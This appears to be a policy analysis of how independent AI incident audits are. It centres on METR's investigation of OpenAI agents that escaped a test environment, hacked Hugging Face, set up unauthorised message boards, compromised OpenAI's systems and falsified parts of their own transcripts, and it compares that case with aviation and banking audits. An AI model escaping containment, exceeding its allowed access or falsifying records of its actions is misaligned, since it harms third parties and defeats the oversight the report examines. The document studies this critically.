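3. Readers cannot see what the auditor left out.
4. The word "independent" therefore gives the report credibility that the process has not earned.

### How well the premises hold up

Companies control scope and access in nearly all current audits, and even government testers depend on the companies' cooperation. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

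The law does little to change this. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The government would then learn about more incidents, but the company would still write the account.

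OpenAI twice invited METR back after METR pointed out gaps in its data, so the company's control is not absolute. But METR could not have insisted on returning.

The best evidence that dependence affects auditors comes from METR, itself an auditor. METR wrote in August that it was "consciously aware" its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Its worry was public-spirited, which makes the problem harder to fix, because an auditor that can refuse a fee still can't easily stop caring whether there will be another audit.

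METR's admission suggests which parts of a report to discount, though it doesn't show how large the effect was. A dependent auditor is under pressure to understate problems, so readers can give more weight to its criticisms than to its reassurances. It can still establish that something went wrong, but it is much less able to establish that nothing else did. An organisation founded to study dangerous AI may also be biased towards finding danger, which complicates this a little.

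Readers can see some of what was left out, so the claim that they cannot is too strong. METR lists the main subjects that were out of scope, and its redaction summary statement covers important removals, though readers still cannot see what would have filled these gaps. The more serious problem is that the auditor may not know about a gap either. Meta's studies of the 2020 US election are a well-documented example.

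### "Independence by permission"

In 2020 Meta began working with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during that year's US election. This was academic research and not an audit, but the academics, like auditors, were studying a company using data that only the company held. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023.

Meta's research partnership on the 2020 US election had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Science*, Wagner called the research rigorous and trustworthy but said it should not be a model for future collaborations, because it was "independence by permission from Meta". He explained his view to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

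The academics had stronger rights over the text than METR has had in most of its work with AI companies. They controlled the research design, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers, and every paper had an academic as its lead author. They took no money from Meta. The academics decided whenever they disagreed with Meta's researchers about methods. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication, and the academics hired their own press team and refused to meet with Meta's press team.

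Meta paid for the studies and kept the raw data. The academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but they could not work with individual users' data on their own computers. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It allowed experiments such as showing people their feeds in reverse chronological order, but not ones that would have required new features. The academics also came from a network of scholars already connected to a programme for sharing Facebook data, so a sceptic could say that Meta had vetted them in advance.

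For one of the papers, the lead researchers wanted data on who follows whom, but Meta would not provide it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have the network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. When the academic objected that Meta had said no, the Meta researcher explained that another paper in the project was using different kinds of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had been holding back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

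This is good evidence for the strict view. The academics controlled every word of the paper, but that didn't help them because they didn't know what they could have asked for.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those papers before the others. The academics agreed, and many of the first headlines were favourable to Facebook. Wagner also gives an innocent explanation for this order, that the experiments were the quickest to analyse and the most likely to get into a leading journal.

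Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the project in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023). He wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that Meta had no authority to restrict their findings. Both sides had registered their plans and hypotheses in advance, so outsiders could check for missing results, and Meta planned to archive anonymised data for other researchers. These are real protections, and Wagner's account supports the claim that Meta could not restrict the findings. But "full operational" independence is hard to reconcile with Meta's power over the data and the experiments.

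A better defence is that the studies would not otherwise exist, which Wagner accepts. In *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (Times Higher Education, 2023), academics on the project said it had shown the huge value of access to such data, but people involved also warned against using it as a model for future collaborations.

Clegg then said that the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went further than the papers did, and *Science* also objected. Although the academics kept Meta from releasing the statement before the papers came out, they couldn't prevent it from interpreting their work.

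The Meta case supports the argument from dependence, but it doesn't support removing the company's control over the report as the remedy. Meta had very little control over drafting. Its influence came from the data, the permitted experiments and the timetable, and an AI company could still use all three if it lost the right to redact. Anyone persuaded by the argument should therefore care more about who can demand the evidence than about who can edit the draft.

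### What readers take "independent" to mean

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the work by METR and Redwood Research a "third-party assessment" in one sentence and their report "independent" in the next. Journalists repeated "independent", the more flattering word. The Washington Examiner, in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), attributed the findings to "an independent review". Fortune used the word in its headline for Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, although the headline also included a promise to explain what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

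METR also put "independent" in its title, but it described OpenAI's terms in the report. Someone who reads that passage can judge how independent the investigation was, but someone who sees only a headline may assume that the investigators worked without restrictions. For those readers, the argument's conclusion is right. Replacing "independent" with "third-party" would be an easy partial fix, because "third-party" means only that the author is not the company, which is true.

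### How air accident investigators treat manufacturers

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal agency to investigate serious AI incidents. They wrote in *The Guardian* that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency* reports that they based the proposal on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes.

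The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates around 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It could not do this without help from the companies involved, so it names some of them as "parties" to an investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration is a party by law, but the NTSB has complete discretion over the rest. It accepts only people with technical expertise it needs and excludes lawyers.

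In a crash investigation, the manufacturer's engineers join a group that is led by an NTSB investigator and might document one aspect of the crash. They sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which bars parties from withholding relevant information. The group records its findings in field notes, which every member signs, and a member who disagrees can add an objection. The investigator then drafts a factual report and sends it to the group for comment, but can finish it without the group's agreement.

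At that point the manufacturer's part in the investigation is largely over. NTSB staff analyse the facts on their own. The manufacturer may submit its own view of the cause, which the NTSB publishes alongside the factual reports. The board then debates the final report at a public meeting, where the parties may not interact with the board.

The airlines' trade association asked for a rule that would let parties see the draft final report, including the analysis. The NTSB replied in *Investigation Procedures* (2017) that it would share drafts when it thought this would benefit an investigation, but it declined to add the practice to its rules.

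The NTSB can also punish a party to an investigation. In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave journalists non-public information about the panel that had blown out of a 737 Max 9 that January, and offered opinions on the cause. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information the agency was producing (*Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media*, NTSB, 2024). Boeing remained a party, and the NTSB said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing.

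International rules give outsiders more of a say over drafts. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the country running an investigation sends its draft final report to the other countries concerned, including those where the aircraft was designed, built and registered. They have sixty days to comment according to training slides from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, or thirty days, extendable to sixty, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. The investigating country must then either amend the report to include the substance of the comments or, if the commenting country prefers, append them. The right to comment belongs to governments, but their representatives often consult technical advisers, who can include the manufacturer's engineers.

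So the model that supporters of the strict view cite lets the company take part in the work. Manufacturers help from the first days, check the facts and put their disagreements on the record, but they do not decide what the report concludes.

Some people think even this is too much. The National Air Disaster Alliance, which wanted victims' families to have a place in investigations, complained to the NTSB that industry representatives with a "strong economic interest in the outcomes" dominated the party process, which it saw as a conflict of interest. The NTSB replied that there was no conflict, since parties only help to gather facts. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because people who help gather facts can influence which facts turn up, as Meta's researchers may have done. The NTSB's ability to collect evidence itself is a better protection.

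### Where the comparison fails

An aircraft manufacturer and an AI company both know their systems better than the investigators do, and both have a lot to lose from the findings. The NTSB's approach would transfer fairly easily to AI. The company could check a draft of the facts, but the auditor would write the analysis alone and publish the company's objections next to it.

An AI auditor such as METR would not have the NTSB's legal powers. NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, inspect and copy records, and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. The NTSB also decides whether a company such as Boeing may take part in an investigation. METR could not have punished OpenAI by excluding it without losing its source of evidence, because OpenAI decided whether METR could take part.

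The evidence is different too. A plane crash is usually hard to hide, and the wreckage exists whether or not the manufacturer cooperates. The main evidence about an AI incident is in logs on the company's servers, and outsiders may never learn that there was anything to investigate. Wreckage also rarely reveals trade secrets, whereas a long record of how an unreleased model reasons could be valuable to a competitor.

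Aviation has some trade secrets, and the NTSB makes the final decision about disclosing them. Companies must mark confidential material, and a federal statute lets the board disclose information related to trade secrets in certain circumstances. Under the board's rules as of 2010, the company could comment before disclosure and normally got at least ten days' notice. A company might accept this from a public agency that answers to Congress, but it could reasonably refuse the same power to a small nonprofit it had invited in.

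Arnold and Llerena would open accident investigations only after clear triggers and limit them to the incident. So tests before a model's release and reviews of a company's risk reports would continue under whatever terms the company agreed to.

### Misread data and dangerous secrets

Outsiders who work without the company's help may get things wrong. METR at first thought "PHASEONE", a term in the OpenAI agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On its third visit, METR learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. If METR had published after the first visit, it could have misdescribed how the agents were organised. METR also needed a second visit to clear up how OpenAI had put its datasets together.

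Letting the company comment on the report would catch most such mistakes, and the NTSB gets manufacturers' help without letting them decide what goes in a report. Better access would also help auditors rely less on the company's explanations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

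Secrets that would help attackers are a harder problem for the strict view, because the auditor may misjudge which details are dangerous. Arnold and Llerena propose that Congress protect certain confidential information by statute, and a public agency could then rule on disputed passages. This would keep the decision away from the company, but it would also let someone other than the auditor remove text from the report.

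No such agency exists yet, so for now the strict view probably needs an exception that lets the company remove the details of a working attack.

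## Company comments on drafts: the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

Under all three views, a company may point out factual mistakes in a draft. But the company can also ask for gentler wording, and an auditor that hopes to be invited back may agree. METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents is the best-documented AI case for judging whether a company's comments correct a report or soften it, because METR published the dates of its drafts and of OpenAI's responses.

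In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19.

### What the investigators could examine

METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no fee, but it analysed the evidence with OpenAI's models, using about $400,000 of free credits.

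OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It told METR that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, but the terms of the investigation did not let METR check this. The end date has better support, because Hugging Face also reports cutting off the agents on July 13 and METR's own evidence matches that date.

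These dates suit an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out much of what the agents did to OpenAI. OpenAI says that agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after July 13. The scope also ended six days before the date OpenAI gives for detecting suspicious activity.

Within those dates, METR could answer seven questions:

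1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The question is fair, and METR essentially answers yes, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, and an impossible task pushes an agent towards cheating. The answer also draws some attention away from how OpenAI trained its models, which METR was not allowed to investigate.

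Outsiders can see how OpenAI narrowed the scope because METR had published its own proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before it agreed to the terms. The first six questions in the terms have close counterparts in the proposal, but the terms omit three others that METR had wanted to ask: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how their behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. According to The Decoder, METR considered the agents' motives and the origin of those motives to be the central questions. Under these terms, METR could describe the agents' reasoning but not explain where it came from.

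The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms, which it had agreed at the outset to let METR describe. That exception is valuable because OpenAI's published contract excerpts make the terms themselves confidential. But nearly all of METR's findings came from OpenAI's private records, so OpenAI had a formal right to redact most of them. Readers would have seen the gaps, and METR would have had to acknowledge them in its redaction summary statement, which probably discouraged heavy redaction.

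### Six drafts in three weeks

METR began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. It asked for more during the first visit, and OpenAI supplied about 200 others and a much larger file of the messages the agents had left for one another. METR received the full message file late on the last day. In the draft it submitted the next evening, METR said it could not draw confident conclusions because it had had so little time with the data and did not know how complete it was.

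Over the following weeks METR submitted five more versions.

| Draft submitted | What METR had done since the previous draft | Transcripts available | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1 | First visit (July 29–31) | About 285 | Feedback on August 2 |
| August 2 | Edited in response to feedback | About 285 | Invitation to return |
| August 7 | Second visit (August 5–6) | About 285 | Feedback and redactions on August 12, and another invitation |
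| August 13 | Edited in response to feedback | About 285 | Agreement to provide most of the further data that METR wanted |
| August 19 | Third visit (August 15–16) | About 1,300 | Feedback and redactions on August 20 |
| August 21 | Edited in response to feedback and redactions | About 1,300 | Redactions and final edits on August 24 |

METR published its report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own. METR wrote three of the six drafts after a visit, when it had new data or had at least spent more time with the existing data. It wrote the other three after receiving only comments from OpenAI.

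The visits changed the report a great deal. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a republished New York Times article, quotes Cotra saying the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. After the second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. On the third, it could match most messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let it work out how large joint projects had developed. It also learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR eventually found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts.

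These findings made the incident look worse. If OpenAI had mainly wanted a mild report, it could have let METR publish a short, inconclusive one after the first visit instead of inviting METR back.

### A draft that brought in more evidence

Showing OpenAI the drafts seems to have helped METR get this evidence. On August 3, METR proposed that OpenAI share a broader set of data, so that METR could be more confident of having seen everything relevant. METR said this was optional and that, to save time, it was happy to go ahead with the existing data as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data, saying it would need substantial extra time to collect the rest.

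In its August 7 draft, METR then told OpenAI how big the gaps might be. METR had taken a random sample of 100 messages and found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, but it could trace only three of the 15 to an agent whose transcript it had. It warned in the draft that it could be missing important events.

OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale. From 2,000 messages, it picked out about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face and traced 25% of them to the transcripts METR had. The search missed some matches, so the true share was probably a little higher, and METR puts it at roughly 30%. OpenAI also searched again for the writers of METR's original 15 messages and found six, where METR had found three.

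This is the case's clearest example of a company's response correcting a draft. OpenAI's figure was somewhat more favorable to OpenAI than METR's, but it came from a much larger sample and confirmed METR's main point, that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI sent the result on August 12 and said it had collected a more complete set of transcripts.

With that set of transcripts, METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board between July 7 and July 13. This is not exactly comparable to the 30% figure, which counted only messages about the attack. The selection method also improved. OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, while the new ones came from a simple search, which METR could inspect, for every agent that had used the message board.

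The draft may have persuaded OpenAI where the request had not, because METR planned to publish a report saying that most of the evidence was missing. OpenAI may also just have needed the nine days to collect the data. Either way, METR benefited from telling OpenAI what it planned to write, and it would have benefited just as much if OpenAI could comment but not redact.

OpenAI's researchers were also well placed to catch errors, of which there were probably many. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk told the New York Times that this analysis was "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents under study. One of METR's analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure for an early draft, and METR did not notice for some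 time. METR also could not rule out that the model had lied to it. An OpenAI reviewer who knew the data might well have noticed that a number looked wrong.

### Edits that outsiders cannot measure

METR says that OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions, and that METR responded by making corrections and editing the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". METR's timeline lists the dates of the feedback but not what OpenAI requested.

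Some of these edits were surely harmless. A team that works until ten at night and drafts a long report within days will write some confusing paragraphs, and OpenAI may have helped by saying which ones. Edits to emphasis and tone are more of a worry because they can change what readers conclude without changing any fact. Suppose the first page of a draft said that the company had excluded the most important questions, and the final version said the same thing on page 20. Both versions would be accurate, but far fewer readers would notice the second. (The example is invented.)

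Outside readers cannot tell from the published report whether OpenAI's comments had this effect. A sentence may be mild because the evidence was mild, because METR preferred cautious wording, or because OpenAI asked for it. METR also rewrote much of the text after each visit, so even a reader with both the first draft and the published report could not easily separate the effect of the comments from that of the new evidence.

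METR made no new visit between the drafts of August 1 and 2, August 7 and 13, or August 19 and 21, so most of the differences within each pair should come from OpenAI's comments. The last pair, together with the published text, would be the most useful to compare because METR had finished its visits by then. The comparison would be imperfect, since feedback can itself contain evidence, as OpenAI's test of the transcripts did, but readers could still see whether criticisms had moved, shrunk or disappeared. For now, only METR and OpenAI can compare the drafts.

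Facts that came from OpenAI are easier to spot. METR often uses the phrase "OpenAI stated" for claims that METR could not check, such as that the main model was a research model not intended for production. A sceptical reader can discount these claims, but no similar label marks a change of emphasis.

METR's praise for OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. METR calls the company "very forthcoming" and the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. Both phrases may have been in the first draft, and OpenAI did hand over more than a thousand transcripts, but an earlier version may also have been less favorable.

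METR admits in a footnote to the sentence about tone that its worry about future investigations affected its judgement calls. METR would have had this worry before OpenAI commented on anything. So even if METR published every draft, readers would see only what changed after OpenAI's feedback, and not anything METR had already decided to leave out.

In the week of publication, one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". METR's list of core takeaways contains no judgement of that kind. This difference is weak evidence that the report was softened, because people write more freely on their own blogs and a forecast about future warnings was well outside the seven questions. The investigator also stressed that the opinions were personal.

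### The limit of thirty excerpts

One of OpenAI's restrictions, meant to protect its intellectual property, limited METR's public report to thirty quoted passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100. In the public report, METR paraphrased other passages and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets.

METR chose the thirty passages it considered most important, so OpenAI could not pick the least embarrassing ones. Raw reasoning can also be a trade secret, but it is not obvious why thirty passages are safe and a hundred are not.

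The restriction affects readers most where the agents' reasoning is hard to interpret. METR was sometimes unsure what part of a passage meant, and put that part of its paraphrase in angle brackets. Readers have only METR's guess at these parts, because they can't try another interpretation without the original words. In one passage, an agent was considering whether a technique for falsifying its transcript would let it cheat on the test. The public report only summarises this passage, because METR had not chosen it as one of the thirty and was too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

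OpenAI's other marked redactions include some context about how it trained and used the main model, some figures, and part of the name that one agent had given itself. Readers may find these redactions excessive, but the markings show them where information was removed.

### What the critics objected to

Most of the published criticism is about scope, time and access. The New York Times article objects that OpenAI dictated the terms, restricted the investigation to a single week, and let the researchers study the agents' logs only in its offices and for only a few days. The formal scope was 18 days, but the article's one-week figure is right in substance because virtually all the transcripts METR reviewed came from July 7 or later.

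Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably more informative about how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Shlegeris is Greenblatt's boss, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the investigators. Changes to METR's wording could not have filled the gap he describes.

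Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejected the idea that secrecy makes proper access impossible. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. That is a reasonable answer to a company that refuses all access, but it is less helpful for deciding what an investigator may publish, since nuclear and aviation inspectors also keep much of what they see confidential.

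Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the investigation to one into a plane crash. He argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of an investigation in this way (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). The comparison fits the choice of dates and questions very well. It fits the comments on drafts less well, because aircraft manufacturers do comment on drafts, though only on the facts.

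Kahn lists questions that the two reports left open, such as why OpenAI did not stop the test and pause training after discovering the agents' message board. He also asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. METR attributes part of the gap in its transcripts to resets of the agents' software environment, so the missing logs may not reflect a decision by anyone at OpenAI. Kahn concludes that a regulator should be able to investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence.

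A former OpenAI safety researcher, who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, gave a more mixed verdict in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*. The researcher credits OpenAI for starting the investigation and making the findings public, but calls the limits on its scope frustrating. The researcher asks, for example, whether the agents would have taken down a hospital's computers to reach their goal. METR wanted to study that kind of question but could not.

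None of these critics identifies a finding that OpenAI softened. It is mildly reassuring that Shlegeris doesn't, because he could have heard about the drafting from his own chief scientist, though he might not have been free to repeat it. The other critics had no way of knowing whether OpenAI had softened any findings.

### How OpenAI and METR replied

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publishing their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said OpenAI would use what it had learned to improve its support for future independent investigations. These comments do not answer the objection about scope or specify what OpenAI asked METR to change.

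METR defended the work more specifically, saying that it stands by its substantive claims and that bringing in outside researchers while a company is still investigating is very valuable. It also said that OpenAI's willingness to share broader data had greatly strengthened the report. The record mostly supports that last claim. OpenAI extended a two-day visit to six days and eventually provided nearly all the relevant transcripts, when it could have stopped after the first draft.

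The newsletter Platformer adds that OpenAI was not obliged to publish this much detail. Without METR's 91-page report, the public would have had only OpenAI's, which is 38 pages long and covers the full two months in less depth. The public still has only OpenAI's account of the weeks METR could not examine. METR did not see that account before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI, however, had been reading METR's drafts since August 1 and used the investigation to inform its own report.

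OpenAI seems to have taken some of the criticism seriously in its next agreements. On November 16 it signed terms with the research labs METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In August, OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and METR's published terms contain no such limit on OpenAI's reasons.

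However, Apollo accepted a new restriction that bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule should prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's honest mistake, but also gives OpenAI some control over findings that rest only on what employees said.

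OpenAI kept control over scope. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, as is the New York Times, but OpenAI's own footnote supports this criticism. METR will again answer narrower questions than it wanted to, and readers can again see the difference because METR published its proposal first.

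## Bank consultants who changed their reports for clients

Only METR and OpenAI can compare the drafts of METR's report, so nobody else knows how much OpenAI's comments changed it. In three banking cases, however, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) obtained drafts, or emails about drafts, from consulting firms whose reports were meant to inform regulators. It found that each firm had changed its report to suit the bank it was reviewing.

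The cases involve two foreign banks that moved money for Iran and other countries under US sanctions. A foreign bank usually sends dollar payments through a branch in the United States, where software checks each payment message against sanctions lists. A bank could evade this check by removing names from the message (wire stripping) or by using a "cover payment", which showed the US branch a transfer between two banks but not the customers behind it. Regulators wanted to know whether the banks had done this on purpose, and many of the edits to the consultants' reports made that harder to see.

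### Deloitte and Standard Chartered

In 2004, New York and federal regulators found weaknesses in Standard Chartered's controls against money laundering and required it to hire a qualified independent consultant. The bank hired Deloitte Financial Advisory Services to look for suspicious transactions from 2002 to 2004, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Bank May Have Hidden $250 Billion in Iran Deals* (2012). Deloitte's report was intended for the regulators.

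Deloitte dropped a planned recommendation from its final report mainly because its client, Standard Chartered, objected, according to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*. The recommendation was about how banks could manipulate wire messages or cover payments to evade controls. International Business Times' *Standard Chartered's Consultancy Deloitte Denies Aiding Money Laundering* quotes an email in which a Deloitte partner wrote that the firm had agreed to drop it because it was "too politically sensitive for both SCB and Deloitte", and added, "That is why I drafted the watered-down version". In 2007 the report helped Standard Chartered persuade regulators that it had fixed its controls.

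The email came to light because DFS was investigating the bank, and it reviewed more than 30,000 pages before issuing its *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012) against Standard Chartered. Deloitte's chief executive called the email "an unfortunate choice of words that was pulled out of context", according to South China Morning Post's *Deloitte chief hits back over 'diluted StanChart report'*. In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to give up consulting work for a year at banks regulated by DFS. The penalty also covered a separate offence, sending Standard Chartered confidential reports about other client banks.

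In 2012, DFS had said that Deloitte's report "intentionally omitted critical information". By the time of the settlement, DFS had found no evidence that Deloitte knew about the bank's violations or helped to conceal them. If that is right, Deloitte cut the recommendation without understanding what this helped to hide. Deloitte may have thought the paragraph was only awkward, because it didn't know what the bank knew about its handling of Iranian payments. An AI auditor could make the same mistake if a company objected to a general remark, such as one about gaps in its logs.

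### PwC and Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi

Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired PwC in 2007 to search a year of its dollar payments for transactions that broke sanctions rules and to present the results to regulators. A DFS court filing, *Defendant Superintendent Maria Vullo's Answer, Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2018), describes in detail what followed.

On May 1, 2008, the bank and PwC gave regulators an interim presentation. The regulators asked whether the bank removed identifying information from wire messages involving Iran, and a very senior bank official "emphatically" denied it. On May 23, the bank showed PwC written instructions that told its staff to remove that information. PwC had recorded the regulators' question in its notes, so it had good reason to know that they had received a false answer.

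PwC at first put the instructions in its draft report and recommended a forensic investigation. It also wrote that if it had known about the instructions at the start, it "would have used a different approach in completing this project". On June 13, senior compliance managers at the bank demanded that PwC remove this warning. In the final report, PwC wrote instead that the instructions "would not have impacted the completeness of the data" and that its methodology "was appropriate".

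The bank made other requests more politely. PwC's draft suggested that the bank's internal auditors find out where the instructions came from, and warned that their findings could affect how readers should evaluate the report. A compliance manager at the bank asked, "can you possibly delete this sentence?" PwC deleted it, along with the recommendation. It also deleted the English translation of the instructions, because the manager thought the words about keeping funds from being frozen "might cause unnecessary concern to the regulators". Corporate Crime Reporter's *PriceWaterhouseCoopers Unit Fined for Improperly Altering a Report* lists further deletions, including a section on how stray characters, as in "SUD#AN", had hidden some transactions from PwC's search software.

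Some of the pressure came from inside PwC. The director who led its data team advised colleagues not to look further into certain cases, because finding something "will open up a whole other can of worms", according to Westfair Online's *PricewaterhouseCoopers hit with regulatory sanctions*.

Regulators relied on the report at least once and probably twice. In late 2008 they lifted an order against the bank, which allowed it to buy a $9 billion stake in Morgan Stanley. Posner (2014) relays a New York Times suggestion that regulators might not have been confident enough to allow the deal if they had read PwC's original warning. In 2013, DFS needed to estimate how many improper payments the bank had made since 2002, but many records were unavailable. The bank suggested extrapolating from PwC's findings, and DFS relied on the report when it agreed a $250 million penalty.

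DFS soon obtained evidence of the edits by reading PwC's correspondence with the bank and taking sworn testimony from eight current and former PwC employees. It published three late drafts of the relevant section alongside the final version. In August 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million and to take no new consulting work at DFS-regulated institutions for two years. The bank paid another $315 million that November, and the manager who had repeatedly asked for deletions resigned (Corporate Crime Reporter's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi Fined $315 Million*).

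PwC replied that the matter concerned a single engagement more than six years old, in which it had identified transactions that its client then reported. Even if true, this does not explain why PwC deleted the warning. Posner notes that the settlement gives only one side and doesn't discuss whether PwC had a reasonable justification. PwC could, for instance, have decided after more work that its data was complete. But it removed the warning only three weeks after seeing the instructions, and the bank had refused the forensic investigation that might have settled the question.

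### Promontory and Standard Chartered

Standard Chartered's lawyers hired the consulting firm Promontory in April 2010 to identify and review the bank's past transactions with sanctioned countries. The bank was reporting its own conduct to regulators at the time, and they would receive Promontory's findings. Promontory earned $54.5 million from the project. The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) relied partly on Promontory's work in September 2012, when Standard Chartered agreed to pay a $340 million penalty.

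A year later DFS began investigating Promontory. Its *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) draws on thousands of documents and sworn testimony from seven current and former employees, and compares draft wording with what Promontory finally submitted.

| Promontory's earlier wording or content | What replaced it | Who prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| The review asks whether the bank processed Iranian payments in a way that "might hide information" or "evade sanctions screening" | The review asks whether Iranian payments "were treated differently" from others | DFS does not say |
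| Some transactions "should be called to the attention of authorities" | They "may be of interest to the authorities" | The bank's in-house lawyer |
| Slide title: "The 77 non-u-turn payments fell into 3 categories" (payments that potentially broke sanctions) | "Categories identified in Amendment Analysis" | The bank's lawyers, who wanted a title that was "more bland" |
| Names of certain branches, with the volume and value of dollar payments each had sent to New York | Nothing | A bank employee |
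| Heading: "New Potential Violations" | "Highlights of Changes", then no heading | A Promontory managing director |

The bank employee said the branches should be removed because US authorities would probably ask further questions if the report named them, and because most of the branches did not yet know about the review. A Promontory analyst testified that the firm cut the data to avoid wasting time arguing with the bank, and would probably have kept it otherwise.

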